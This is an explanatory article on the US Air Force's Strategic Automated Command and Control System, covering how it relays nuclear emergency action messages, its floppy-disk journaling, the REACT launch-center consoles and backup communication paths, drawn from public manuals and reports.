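# The computers that carry US nuclear orders: the Strategic Automated Command and Control System and its replacement

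## What do message-handling computers do in nuclear command?

The Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS) is a US Air Force network that carries coded orders and reports between nuclear headquarters, missile launch centers and bomber bases. It entered service in 1963 and received a major update in 1988, according to *Strategic Automated Command Control System*, a 1999 reference page from the Federation of American Scientists. The public mostly knows it for its age. The journalist Valerie Insinna reported in *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system...* that it ran on 8-inch floppy disks until June 2019.

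SACCS is one part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links the president uses to direct nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that NC3 includes 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Department of Defense to spend $154 billion on sustaining and modernizing them from 2025 through 2034.

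### From warning to order

When a satellite detects the heat of a missile launch, ground radars, which work on a different physical principle, may then confirm the track. Commanders judge whether an attack is under way and give their assessment to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on an emergency conference call. Only the president can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. If the president gives an order, command centers turn it into a message, communications links carry it to the crews who control the weapons, and the crews act on it and report back. SACCS is part of the later stages of this chain, carrying orders out from headquarters and bringing reports in.

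*Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's nuclear weapons handbook, divides nuclear command into five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. Most of these functions stop if the message network fails, although the network performs none of them by itself.

Every part of NC3 must meet two competing demands, which *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) calls the "always/never" requirement. Crews must always be able to carry out a launch that the president orders, whatever the conditions, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without presidential authority. A computer that relays messages breaks the "always" half if it loses or delays a real order, and the "never" half if it delivers a false or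 garbled message that a crew accepts as an order. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Charter for the Centralized Direction, Management, Operation, and Technical Support* (2007) of the system made both halves policy. Under it, changes to the system must ensure that orders arrive on time and with high confidence, and that nothing happens except what the president intends.

### Orders, directions and reports

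An emergency action message (EAM) is a short coded message that carries orders to nuclear forces. An order to launch would travel as an EAM, so the military often tests the systems that distribute EAMs.

*Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications* (2019), a U.S. Air Force budget document, lists force direction messages separately from EAMs but does not define them. They most likely carry instructions on posture and movement, specifying which aircraft go where and at what state of readiness. The same document gives the network's purpose as the effective deployment of bombers, reconnaissance aircraft, tankers and land-based missiles. John Harvey, a former Pentagon official, notes that a president may redeploy forces or adjust their posture simply to send a deterrent signal. "Force direction" is also the name of one of the five NC3 functions, where it has a wider meaning that Cortino and Murphy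 give as carrying out policy on executing, terminating and disabling nuclear weapons.

The computers also carry force status reports from the field to headquarters. Commanders need to know which forces are ready before they use or move them. A report might show that a missile is down for maintenance or that a bomber has returned to alert. The Joint Chiefs treat this "report back" as a separate requirement from the delivery of orders.

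SACCS has also carried a good deal of traffic other than nuclear orders. In 1999 the Federation of American Scientists listed current intelligence, warnings and damage assessments among its contents, along with a connection to the Air Force's weather center. The squadron that runs SACCS has two round-the-clock operations centers, which process more than 84 million US Strategic Command messages a year, according to *3-D printing solves maintenance issue*, a May 2022 Air Force news story by Cason. That is about 230,000 a day. Cason does not break the figure down by system or type, but most of those messages must be routine, and hardly any can be orders to nuclear forces.

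### Why short text, and why several paths

A nuclear order goes out as a short coded text largely because it may have to travel over a channel that carries very little data, such as very low frequency radio. The Department of Defense is buying new receivers for that band because its signals carry EAMs over very long distances and through the interference that nuclear detonations cause. A message short enough for very low frequency radio will also fit every other channel, so headquarters can send the same text over all of them. The coding hides the content from outsiders and lets the crew check that the message is genuine.

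Sending a message by several paths guards against the loss of any one, since a broken cable does not affect radio, and a disturbance in the upper atmosphere that blocks a satellite signal does not affect cable. The Joint Staff's older message processor had several such paths. According to *Improved Emergency Message Automatic Transmission System (IEMATS)*, a short technical description, its primary route was the Automatic Digital Network, a military data network of the time, and its alternates were a separate alerting network, Air Force satellites, low frequency radio and high frequency radio.

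These paths differ most in what planners expect of them after a nuclear attack begins. A survivable path is one that engineers have designed to keep working during and after such an attack. The Department of Defense describes NC3 as two layers on this basis. A day-to-day layer of buildings and communications handles normal operations, and beneath it runs a tougher layer, the "thin-line", which must keep the president in touch with commanders through any threat. Satellites hardened against nuclear effects are survivable, and so are certain aircraft. The E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, can serve as a flying command center for the president. The E-6B, a converted Boeing 707, relays orders to submarines, bombers and missile control centers, and its crew can launch land-based missiles if the underground launch centers cannot. (Cortino and Murphy write that one E-4B is always in the air. The Department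 of Defense, which operates the aircraft, describes one as always ready to take off within minutes, and its account is the safer one.)

The U.S. Air Force calls SACCS the "primary non-survivable" means of receiving and disseminating emergency action messages (EAMs), force direction messages and force status reports. "Primary" means that it is the ordinary route in peacetime and in a crisis, up to the point of attack. "Non-survivable" means that nobody plans to depend on it once warheads have landed, not that the network is flimsy or unimportant.

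The 1960s network was supposed to be survivable, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Strategic Air Command Digital Network (SACDIN), the 1980s system whose equipment became the message-carrying part of SACCS, was meant to work during and after an attack as well as in peacetime. By fiscal year 2016, however, the U.S. Air Force's *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications* described the network as "non-survivable". Neither that edition nor the 2019 one gives a reason. Planners may have raised their standard, or lost confidence that fixed lines and known headquarters would survive a first strike. Cason's 2022 story credits the squadron with "nuclear-survivable" communications, but that phrase covers the unit's work in general. The budget documents are the better guide because they describe the network itself.

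SACCS, the non-survivable peacetime network, had links into the wartime networks. The U.S. Air Force's *Strategic Automated Command Control System-Data Transmission Subsystem (SACCS-DTS) Network Security Plan* (1998) lists direct interfaces from SACCS to a satellite communications system and to the Survivable Low Frequency Communications System.

### Who uses SACCS and who runs it

The main user is US Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces, headquartered at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. The system connects it to bomber and tanker bases and to launch control centers, the underground posts from which two-officer crews control land-based missiles. The U.S. Air Force's *Strategic Automated Command Control System-Data Transmission Subsystem (SACCS-DTS) Operation* (2000), an operating manual, also covers Air National Guard and Air Force Reserve units. The Federation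 of American Scientists counted 93 active nodes in 1999, with 20 more Guard sites due to join. The Air Force's 2019 budget document does not list missile submarines among the forces SACCS serves. They depend on other links, including the E-6B aircraft.

The 595th Strategic Communications Squadron, also at Offutt, operates and maintains the network. Its commander spoke for SACCS when Insinna visited in 2019, and the squadron was still running the network in Cason's 2022 account. The organization above it has since changed. The unit's official lineage, Musser's *595 Strategic Communications Squadron (AFGSC)* (2025), records that the Air Force activated the squadron in October 2016 under the 595th Command and Control Group and moved it to the new 95th Wing on February 28, 2025. *New Air Force 'Doomsday' Wing Boosts Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports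 that the Air Force then closed the old group. The wing set up an operations group in April 2026, so the squadron's immediate parent may have changed again.

### What SACCS does not do

SACCS carries text and keeps a record of it. It does not control missile launches, although coverage of its floppy disks left many people thinking that 1970s computers did. Insinna compared the network to AOL Instant Messenger, the 1990s chat program, and described it as one of many overlapping systems that Strategic Command uses to send EAMs.

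Strategic Command distinguishes between receiving an order and carrying it out when it measures reliability. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, quotes a Strategic Command instruction that defines a reliability figure for command and control procedures as the probability that crews "will receive a valid Emergency Action Message" and then perform every action needed to commit a weapon. A network like SACCS can affect only whether crews receive the message. The crews perform the remaining actions with separate equipment.

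SACCS has processed data as well as transmitted it. According to the U.S. Air Force manual of 2000, computers took in reports from every level, including the launch control centers, and presented summaries to headquarters command posts "without intermediate human handling". The summaries were not decisions, but commanders who read them relied on a program to have added up the reports correctly. Cason also states that SACCS provides "rapid re-targeting of ICBMs" (land-based intercontinental missiles), which is a separate act from launching them. This is consistent with a network that delivers new targeting instructions to launch centers, though Cason does not describe the mechanism.

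### Store-and-forward, time slots and packets

Three technical ideas recur in the history of SACCS and its replacement. They answer different questions, and a single network can combine them.

In a store-and-forward network, each relay saves the whole message before sending it on. Suppose headquarters sends a message at 2:00 to a bomber base whose terminal is off for repair. The relay nearest the base holds the message and delivers it when the terminal comes back at 2:40. The sender does not have to resend it or know about the fault. SACCS relay computers worked this way, and in 2019 the Air Force planned to replace them with the Navy Automated Message Store and Forward system.

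Time-division multiplexing (TDM) lets several users share one line by dividing time into short slots and giving each channel the same slot in every round. If four terminals share a line that carries 9,600 bits per second, each gets every fourth slot and therefore always has 2,400 bits per second. The terminals need no addresses on the line because the position of a slot shows whose data it holds. Each terminal's capacity is predictable, but an idle terminal's share is wasted because other terminals can't use its slots.

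Internet Protocol (IP) is the internet's standard set of rules for packets and their addresses. A computer splits a message into packets and writes the destination's numerical address on each one. Devices called routers read the address and send the packet along any available line. If a line fails after carrying the first of three packets, routers can send the other two by another route, and the receiving computer puts all three in order. Nobody has to reserve capacity in advance. SACCS was already splitting its messages into packets in 2000, but under its own rules rather than IP.

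An office can use IP to link its computers without connecting them to the internet, and a military network can do the same on a larger scale. The Department of Defense now requires modern NC3 systems to be able to run on "internet-like networks", and it acknowledges that this policy can introduce new vulnerabilities.

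## How did SACCS carry a message from headquarters to the field?

In November 2000, the U.S. Air Force issued a 142-page operating manual for the network, Air Force Instruction 33-107, volume 4, which describes the system as it was then. Operators had to work from the manual, so it is very detailed, covering subjects from the route of a message to the right kind of pen for labeling a disk.

### Ten large computers and the terminals below them

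SACCS was a hierarchy of computers connected by dedicated, encrypted lines. Two subnet communications processors were at the top, one at Offutt and one at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Eight base communications processors formed the next level, at bases such as Minot in North Dakota and Dyess in Texas. The terminals and smaller computers at the bottom were in wing command posts (the operations centers of bomber and tanker wings), at high frequency radio sites and at missile bases. The Federation of American Scientists gives these processor numbers and a 1999 total of 93 active nodes.

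Only those ten were accountable processors, the relay computers that recorded each message and stayed responsible for it until they delivered it or another accountable processor accepted it. The U.S. Air Force's 1998 security plan required an accountable node to be able to keep an electronic inventory of the messages it processed. A 1997 Air Force security instruction lists the nodes that did not qualify, including the wing command posts, the radio sites and the processors at missile bases. These computers had their own disk drives, but each relied on a "parent" subnet or base processor to keep its journal.

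Messages between bases could bypass the top of the hierarchy because some base processors were linked directly. A sample status report in the 2000 manual shows one base processor with five lines: one each to a subnet processor, another base processor and a wing command post, and two to missile base processors. The manual gives the example of a message from the Minot processor to the one at F.E. Warren, a missile base in Wyoming, and notes that a subnet processor would have no record of it. Operators at Offutt controlled the whole network, but no single site held a record of everything it carried.

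According to the manual, a base processor had 16 others to deal with, which would make 17 accountable processors rather than ten. The higher number most likely comes from old text, since several of the manual's worked examples are dated April 1991, before most of that decade's base closures. The Federation's count of ten is probably better for the late 1990s.

### Writing the message

For example, an officer at Offutt might send a message to the wing command post at Altus Air Force Base in Oklahoma, which in the manual's examples received its traffic through the base processor at Dyess. The officer used a terminal with a screen, a keyboard and a printer. The top 19 of the screen's 24 lines were for writing, the next was a row of dashes, and the last four showed notices from the computer, such as the number of messages waiting and whether the keyboard was working.

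The officer first set a classification level for the session, then wrote a header containing the message's precedence, its addresses and a two-character code for its type. Precedence was one of four letters, Z, O, P or R, which in US military usage stand for flash, immediate, priority and routine. A header could hold up to 50 addresses, and an officer with a longer list could use group addresses that each stood for several sites. For regular reports, the officer filled in the blanks on a stored form, and the rest of the form was locked.

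A message could run to 51 lines of 80 characters, or 4,080 characters including the header. The computer's memory had room for a 52nd line, but the system used it for the line that identified the sender. Anything longer had to go as a series of up to 99 numbered messages.

When the officer pressed the transmit key, the computer checked the header before sending the message. It rejected a message with no valid address, more than 50 addresses, an impossible precedence or a classification that did not match the session, and it showed the reason on the screen. The computer checked only the message's form, so a message with the wrong instruction would have passed if it was correctly laid out and addressed.

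The computer then cut the message into packets of up to 256 characters. The longest message, at 4,080 characters, needed 16 packets, or slightly more if the routing information that each packet carried counted toward the 256 characters.

### How responsibility moved along the line

The packets went first to the sender's parent processor, the subnet processor at Offutt. It wrote the message to its journal, gave it a serial number and a time, and sent a copy back to the officer's printer. The Air Force called this the "comeback" copy. It confirmed to the officer that the processor was now responsible for delivering the message, but not that Altus had received it.

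The Offutt processor next sent the message to Dyess, the accountable processor for Altus. When Dyess acknowledged receipt, responsibility for the message passed from Offutt to Dyess. Dyess then sent the message to Altus and remained responsible for it until it arrived.

A SACCS processor recorded a message to disk before it sent the comeback copy acknowledging it, so from then on at least one computer had a copy on disk and was responsible for delivering it. If the processor had acknowledged the message first and lost power before recording it, the sender would already have stopped tracking the message, and no computer further along would have had a copy.

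Deliveries sometimes failed, usually because a line or a terminal was out of service. If the Dyess processor could not reach Altus, it printed a notice for its operator, who worked at a teletypewriter beside the machine. The officer at Offutt could also receive a service message listing the addresses the message had not reached. The officer could then send the message again, or the Dyess operator could wait for the line to return and type a command to deliver the message from the journal. Forwarding a stored message after an outage was therefore not fully automatic, because the operator had to see the notice and remember to act on it.

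Some failures were permanent. The network would not deliver a message to a terminal whose authorized classification was too low or that was not allowed to receive that type of traffic. It still delivered the message to all other addressees and reported the failure to the sender.

### Arrival

At Altus, the printer printed an ordinary message once, with its classification at the top and bottom of each page, and a notice appeared on the screen. Messages for display waited in a queue, ordered by precedence and then by arrival, until the operator pressed a key to see the next one. This kept incoming messages from disturbing whatever the operator was writing.

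An EAM got different treatment. The printer produced two copies, a lamp on the keyboard blinked and an alarm sounded for about ten seconds. The manual gives the operator three steps:

1. Press one key to silence the alarm.
2. Read the message and check that it is valid, using separate regulations.
3. Press a second key, reserved for EAMs, which sends an acknowledgement to the originator.

By pressing the reserved key, the operator at Altus confirmed to the originator that a person had the message. The computers' own acknowledgements, such as the one from Dyess to Offutt, showed only that the text had reached a machine. The operator also had to judge whether the order was genuine, because the network checked only addresses, formats and classification levels. The operator had 80 seconds from receipt to press the key. Pressing it also placed the message in what the manual calls a "comparison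 queue", presumably so that the operator could compare it with further copies.

The system also had fallbacks for a broken printer. A wing command post had two terminals that served as each other's alternates, so a message for one would print at the other with a mark to show the change. A site with one terminal used its parent processor as the alternate. If both printers at a command post were down, the operator received a notice about an ordinary message and could fetch it later. An EAM went to the screen queue, with the usual lamp and alarm. The operator read it, copied it by hand onto the standard form if necessary, and saved it to disk to print later.

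### Fifteen seconds

EAMs had to arrive quickly as well as reliably. SACDIN's designers put special emphasis on delivering an EAM from end to end within 15 seconds, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Federation gives no measured times to show how often the network met this requirement. The 15 seconds must cover only the time taken by the machines, since the operator alone had 80 seconds to respond.

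Short messages mattered because they took little time to send. The network's standard modem normally sent 4,800 bits per second. At eight bits per character, a message of one full packet is 2,048 bits and would take roughly 0.4 seconds to cross a line. If one line joined Offutt to Dyess and another joined Dyess to Altus, the two crossings would take less than a second, leaving 14 seconds for the computers to check, record and print the message.

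The longest permitted message is 32,640 bits, which takes 6.8 seconds to cross each line. In a store-and-forward network the two crossings cannot overlap, so together they would take 13.6 seconds, leaving almost none of the 15-second limit for other work. At the modem's slower setting of 2,400 bits per second, they would take 27 seconds. The limit was therefore easy to meet with a short coded order but close to impossible with a full page. These figures leave out packet headers and error checking, and by 2000 newer units had replaced some of the modems.

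Other traffic could also slow an EAM down. When a processor ran out of memory for messages in transit, it stopped passing routine messages but kept passing those of higher precedence, including EAMs. The manual calls this throttling. The processor printed notices when throttling began and ended, so that operators along the route knew why routine reports were late. If the congestion did not ease, the processor restarted itself to clear it.

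The manual also describes alternate routing as a remedy for an addressee that is out of service. An operator could assign a second terminal to receive a site's messages. The system could also make this switch automatically when a terminal failed, then cancel it when the terminal recovered. Each processor held a table of routes to every destination, which the operator could print along with the state of each line. If a line between two relays failed, the direct lines between base processors gave a processor more than one new path to choose from, but the manual does not explain how it chose.

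### What each floppy disk did

SACCS used floppy disks for several separate jobs, and the U.S. Air Force gave each drive a fixed purpose. A base processor had six drives, and a wing command post had two.

| Disk | Contents | Base processor | Wing command post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | The program that the computer ran | Drive 02, while loading | Drive 02, while loading |
| Dump | A copy of memory, made at a restart | Drive 02, after loading | Drive 02, after loading |
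| Menu | Stored forms and messages, and new software on arrival | Drive 12 | Drive 12 |
| Journal | The record of messages | Drives 22 and 23 | None |
| Spare drives | Normally empty; used to read old journals or to stand in for another drive | Drives 24 and 25 | None |

The computer read its whole program from a start-up disk into memory and then ran from memory. The operator took the disk out once loading had finished, so a failed disk was a problem only the next time somebody had to load the system. The operator also had to type in the date and time during loading. The manual says these must be accurate because the processor used them to organize the journal, and it would file messages under the wrong hour if the clock was wrong.

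The **menu disk** held the forms for routine reports and any messages that an operator wanted to keep. Each terminal could save up to 80 messages on it, with a combined limit of 180,992 characters. The computer could not list the saved messages, so, according to the manual, operators should write their own index and save it as the first message. Offutt could also send new software over the network. The receiving computer saved the program to the menu disk, and the operator then merged it into the start-up disk and reloaded.

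Each base processor kept a journal disk, which recorded the traffic to and from every terminal and smaller computer the processor was accountable for. The processor wrote to one disk while a second stood ready in the next drive, and switched when the first was full. Operators also changed the disk at the end of each day, Greenwich time, and the computer printed the start and end times for the label. The manual recommends two small cardboard signs, "CURRENT" and "SPARE", for the operator to swap between the drive doors. A 1997 U.S. Air Force instruction on managing the software required base processors to keep their old journals for 10 days and subnet processors to keep theirs for 30.

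A base processor could not run without a journal. If neither journal drive had a usable disk, it stopped accepting messages, sending them and responding to its operator. This reduced availability, since a missing floppy disk could stop a relay that served a whole group of bases. But accountability required a processor to record the messages it handled, so the design made it stop instead of passing on messages that nobody could trace afterward.

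Journals also filled up quickly, so operators normally left the network's own control messages out of them. The manual claims that this cut the number of disk changes "by as much as 386 percent". A reduction can't exceed 100 percent, so the figure probably means that recording the control messages could multiply disk changes several times over.

When the computer detected a fault in its own operation, it restarted and copied its memory to a dump disk. Programmers at Offutt could then work out what had gone wrong. Sites kept each used dump disk for at least ten days and could send its contents to Offutt over the network at low priority, which took 30 to 60 minutes.

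A restart left the program in memory and kept the messages that the computer was processing. A reload wiped the memory and ended all traffic in progress, so the manual reserves it for power-ups, software changes and last resorts. Copying the memory during a restart should have taken no more than 30 seconds. That is twice the limit for delivering an EAM, so a restart at the wrong moment could have made one late on that route, although the same message would also have been traveling by other routes.

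The manual is inconsistent about whether a restart destroys the queue of messages waiting for display on the screen. It does according to one chapter, but the next chapter describes the queue as surviving. The difference would have mattered only when the printers were down and operators could read messages only on the screen. Even then, an operator who had saved an EAM to disk as instructed would not have lost it.

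The system depended on careful handling of its disks. Under the manual, operators could not touch a disk's surface, bend the disk, or bring a telephone receiver near it, because the receiver contained a magnet. They had to label disks with felt-tip pen, since graphite from a pencil could contaminate the disk and ruin the drive.

### Recovering missed messages

A site could use the journals to catch up after an outage. Suppose the line to Altus failed for five minutes. Once the line was working again, the operator at Altus could type a retrieval command naming the Dyess processor, which would search its journal and send whatever it found to the Altus printer. If the operator gave no times, the processor searched the last ten minutes. It returned at most ten messages per request, so catching up after a longer outage took several requests, which had to be at least 30 seconds apart.

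Older messages took longer to retrieve because their disks were no longer in the drives. The processor printed a request for the right journal, and the operator at Dyess had to find it on the shelf and put it in a spare drive. Retrieved copies had a printed line of dashes, which would have helped readers tell old messages from new ones.

A terminal could retrieve only messages it had sent or messages addressed to it. Only the message service center at Offutt could retrieve other terminals' messages.

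Recovery was harder when a base processor had itself been cut off. The missing messages had never reached it, so they were in the journals of the processors that had tried to send them. The operators of those machines had to deliver them one processor at a time. If they did nothing, each terminal at the isolated base would have had to send a separate request to every other accountable processor in the network. The manual puts this at 16 requests, though by the Federation's count of processors it would have been nine. This work was necessary because the network had no central record, but that also meant the loss of one processor did not erase the whole network's records.

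### The desktop terminal

By 2000 the U.S. Air Force had begun to connect ordinary personal computers to the network alongside its older equipment. It called them SACCS desktop terminals. They ran Windows 98, and their users, who included Guard and Reserve units, wrote messages in Microsoft Word 97 with a set of added buttons. According to the manual, the Air Force chose PCs because they cost less to maintain, were smaller, and were already familiar to users.

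Base processors had few sockets for new lines, so four PCs shared one connection through an additional computer, the port expansion processor, which stood beside the base processor. Each PC connected to the port expansion processor over a leased telephone line with an encrypting telephone at the end.

When a user pressed the transmit button, Word saved the message as a text file. A second program converted the file to the SACCS format and split it into the usual packets. The expansion processor passed these to the base processor, which recorded the message and returned an acknowledgement with a serial number and time. The PC then printed the comeback copy and deleted the file. If no acknowledgement came, the PC tried again, and after three failed attempts it warned the user that the message had not reached SACCS.

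Incoming messages followed the same path in reverse. The PC printed each message, deleted it from the hard drive and only then sent an acknowledgement, so the acknowledgement confirmed that the message had been printed, not just received. For an EAM, the PC also displayed a prompt for the user to acknowledge the message by pressing a key.

Users could type messages in Word 97 on the new PC terminals, but the PCs stored no messages permanently. The lasting copy was still in the parent processor's journal, which was kept on an 8-inch floppy disk.

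The PCs also created problems. A user who accidentally started the communications program twice would cause "serious communications problems", according to the manual. The PCs were harder to supervise than the older nodes, which automatically reported their restarts, line failures and equipment faults to the network's control center at Offutt, as the U.S. Air Force had noted in 1997. The center's display could not yet show the PCs or the expansion processors. Until the Air Force fixed this, sites had to tell its controllers about any PC that had been unable to send or receive for more than 15 minutes.

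## What happens when a message reaches a missile launch center?

SACCS delivers messages for the land-based missile force to launch control centers. Each center has two officers on duty and is primarily responsible for ten missiles. The missiles stand in unmanned silos at least three miles away. Five centers make up a squadron, and each can monitor all 50 of the squadron's missiles. The Air Force had 45 operational centers in 2019, according to its budget document *Minuteman Squadrons* (2019).

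*Appendix 10.1 Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description* (2018), by Cannon, a retired chief master sergeant, describes the inside of a center as the Air Force equipped it from about 1968. The center is a buried capsule behind a blast door. The floor hangs on four shock isolators because the ground could heave violently in an attack. The officers' chairs have harnesses and slide along rails, so an officer can reach different machines without unstrapping.

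### The SACCS terminal underground

The SACCS equipment in a launch center was a hardened user terminal element, a terminal protected against nuclear effects. According to a briefing slide titled *Air Wing Communications Processor (AWCP)*, bomber and tanker wings had a similar type of equipment, but their command posts were "soft" sites. The U.S. Air Force's 1997 security instruction listed the hardened terminal as non-accountable and allowed the missile officer on duty to act as its alternate security officer.

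Strategic Air Command's historians credited SACDIN, the 1980s network behind these terminals, with the first two-way message communications between headquarters and the launch centers. Technicians began installing the equipment in the centers in November 1986. Cannon's account of the older layout supports the claim. The communications racks printed incoming text, and headquarters spoke to crews over a one-way loudspeaker. "When SAC told you something, no response was necessary," Cannon writes. Crews already had telephones and a high frequency voice radio, so the claim holds only for text. Still, crews could now answer headquarters in writing, which mattered because the network had to carry status reports as well as orders.

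### Working at separate machines

Before the 1990s, the equipment in a launch center was spread around the room. The commander's console stood at the far end. It had a column of colored lights for each of the ten missiles, with radio controls above the lights and alert speakers to one side. The deputy's console stood along the wall, with a printer for low-frequency radio messages above it and three racks of communications equipment to its right. An enthusiast's website, *Rapid Execution And Combat Targeting System*, puts the two officers 12 feet apart.

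The same order could come out of several of these machines. Crews had to gather and sort the printouts and set aside the repeats, according to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, a history written by a military enthusiast. Fewer people were available to do this after the mid-1970s, when the Air Force cut its missile crews by a third and began to let one of the two officers sleep during a 24-hour shift. Each new communications system then added steps for whoever was awake. By 1987 Strategic Air Command was complaining that piecemeal additions had led to "task saturation" and "the potential for error, particularly in a crisis situation".

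### What REACT brought together

In the mid-1990s, the Air Force's Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT) program installed a single two-person console in each of 50 launch centers. The Air Force declared the main version fully operational in July 1996. The program cost $650 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, which reproduces a program description from the time.

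The REACT console has two halves. The weapon system control element monitors and commands the missiles. The other half is the higher authority communications/rapid message processing element (HAC/RMPE). "Higher authority" means everyone above the crew in the chain of command, from US Strategic Command up to the president. According to the U.S. Air Force's 2019 budget document, the replacement for SACCS needs an adapter to connect to the HAC/RMPE.

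The message half brings four communications systems together, according to the Federation of American Scientists:

- SACCS, over land lines
- the Air Force Satellite Communications System
- the Survivable Low Frequency Communications System, a radio network
- a super high frequency satellite terminal for the missile force

Nuclear Companion lists only the first three, but the Federation's list is probably better because it comes from the program's own description. SACCS was the usual route. Another briefing slide, *Subnet Communications Processor (SCP)*, describes the SACCS computer at Offutt as the primary network for carrying REACT messages from national leaders to the missile force. The hardened SACCS terminals still appear in the Air Force's 1997 instruction, a year after the consoles were in place, so REACT seems to have received SACCS messages through the existing terminals rather than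 replacing them.

The commander now sits on the left and the deputy on the right, with shared equipment between them. Each officer has a keyboard with a trackball and two 15-inch color screens, one for messages from higher authority and one for the missiles. The keyboard can connect to either the message computer or the weapon computer, but only one at a time.

When a message comes in, the message computer discards duplicates received over other systems, signals the crew, and displays the text when an officer calls it up. It also shows an alarm if a communications system has a fault. An officer can also write a message at the console, store it, and send it over more than one system.

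Nuclear Companion divides the incoming messages into three kinds: EAMs, force direction messages and "non-action" messages. It describes force direction messages as targeting orders for the missiles. This fits the retargeting role that Cason gives SACCS, though the term probably has a broader meaning for the bomber force. Nuclear Companion also calls EAMs launch orders, which is too narrow because the same history notes that some EAMs announce changes in alert level.

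### Was the new console faster?

REACT's clearest improvement was faster retargeting. The Federation of American Scientists reports that it took only a few minutes, compared with 30 or 40 on the previous system. Nuclear Companion puts the previous system's time at 25 minutes per missile, and the older computers could retarget only one missile at a time in each squadron. At that rate, a squadron's 50 missiles would take almost 21 hours, close to the Air Force's estimate of 20.5 hours for the whole force with all squadrons working in parallel.

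The benefit for message handling is harder to measure. A photograph caption from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, *Boeing LGM-30G Minuteman III*, describes the console as faster than older systems but gives no times. Nuclear Companion's history claims that crews used to leave their seats to fetch printouts. A former crew commander from Minot disputes this in a comment on the page, recalling that the deputy could reach the SACCS and radio printouts without sliding the chair. The commander also thought that the old layout gave crews a better view of events and that a crew using it would have been faster than a REACT crew.

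Cannon's floor plan partly supports the objection, since it shows the racks beside the deputy's console. But the former commander judged REACT from a video and had not worked with it. REACT probably saved crews less walking and more sorting than its admirers suggest.

Automatic sorting also gave software the job of deciding whether a message repeats an earlier one. Before REACT, an officer could check this by comparing three printouts. If the software mistook a new order for a repeat, the crew would not see the order.

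### What the computer does and what the officers do

| Task | Before REACT | With REACT |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the text | Separate receivers | Separate receivers feeding one computer |
| Sort messages and remove repeats | Crew | Computer |
| Alert the crew | Alarms and loudspeakers | Computer |
| Present the text | Printouts from several machines | Screen |
| Decode the order | Crew, using classified documents | Crew, perhaps with help from the computer |
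| Confirm that the order is genuine | Crew | Crew |
| Carry out the order | Both officers together | Both officers together |

The least certain part of this table is how much of the decoding and authentication the computer does. In one passage, Nuclear Companion describes messages as appearing on the screen "after authentication", which suggests that the computer has already authenticated them. In another, the crew authenticates an order by comparing its codes with codes from a safe that has two locks. The second version is more convincing because a computer cannot check a message against a sealed document in a locked safe, and because the SACCS manual of 2000, which the Air Force issued four years after REACT was in service, left the operator to judge validity. The computer may well reject text that arrives damaged or in the wrong form, which some writers would loosely call authentication.

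The National Park Service, which preserves a retired launch center in South Dakota, describes the officers' steps in *EWO Countdown*. The account covers a center from before REACT. An alarm sounds and the officers hear a coded message over the speaker. They verify that it is authentic, unlock a small red safe and take out two launch keys, one each. They then strap themselves into their chairs and begin the countdown.

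Once the officers sat side by side, the Air Force could no longer rely on distance to stop one person from turning both keys. The REACT console instead has switches on separate panels that four hands must operate at the same time. According to the museum's caption, a single person cannot launch a missile from it. Normally a second launch center must also send a launch command, so the two officers in one capsule cannot complete a launch by themselves.

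A message probably cannot pass through the console and launch a missile without the crew. A veteran of the older centers, commenting on Nuclear Companion's history, insists that the crew must execute a launch order manually, and that no electronic link lets the message computer start or stop a launch. The site's author accepted the correction. The veteran served before REACT, so the comment is not firsthand evidence about the new console, but it is consistent with the museum's caption. The Federation of American Scientists describes the message half of REACT as passing instructions to the weapon half "for processing", which might suggest that a message could launch a missile without the crew. The two descriptions are compatible if the message half passes on data such as new targets and only the officers' switches can send the launch command.

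According to *Appendix 4.1 Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (2016), new Air Force missile crew officers spent two to three months at Vandenberg, in California, and had to show high proficiency in both processing war orders and the missile system. They practiced in a simulated launch center, then trained for another month or two at their own base before their first real shift.

### When a path fails

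The radio and satellite receivers guard against the loss of SACCS's land lines, some of which are leased commercial lines. They operate at the same time as SACCS, so a crew does not have to switch to a backup to receive an order. If the land line fails, the console shows an alarm, and the order can still appear on the same screen from another receiver.

A crew without SACCS has fewer ways to reply to headquarters than to receive its messages, because some of the backup equipment can only receive. One example is the Modified Miniature Receive Terminal, which the Air Force added to the centers to make communications faster and more robust, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Improved Emergency Message Automated Transmission System (IEMATS)*.

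Cannon describes direct voice lines in the older centers, which connected each center to the other four in its squadron and to the squadron's command post. A crew whose printer had failed could use them to ask its neighbors what they had received. The main centers also had five buried high frequency antennas. A small explosive charge pushed one up through the ground, and if a blast destroyed it, the crew could raise the next.

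A launch center communicates with its missiles over a separate network of buried cables. All five centers in a squadron share this network by time slots, normally one each. As a backup, if one center can't reach its missiles, another can take over its slot. An alarm sounds if two centers try to use the same slot. The 2010 incident in which a squadron lost contact with 50 missiles involved this network, not SACCS.

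### Later work on the centers

The Air Force has replaced the equipment around REACT in stages, beginning with the receivers. In December 2005, after more than seven years of work, it installed the last of 50 new emergency communications systems, at Minot, as Fox reported in *Product center finishes $250 million comm program* (2005). The new equipment replaced the low frequency system, which dated from 1962, and connected the centers to the hardened Milstar satellites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In 2012 the Air Force ordered upgrades to 46 of these satellite terminals under a $9.4 million contract, which Welsh describes in *ESC working to improve communications for ICBM nuclear execution forces* (2012).

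A $128 million program to extend the life of REACT began in 2006 and covered the console's memory cards, hard disks and displays. Defense Industry Daily's *$8.8M to Upgrade Minuteman III Control Systems* reports an order for color flat-panel displays, hardened against nuclear effects, for 50 consoles and 19 training and test sites.

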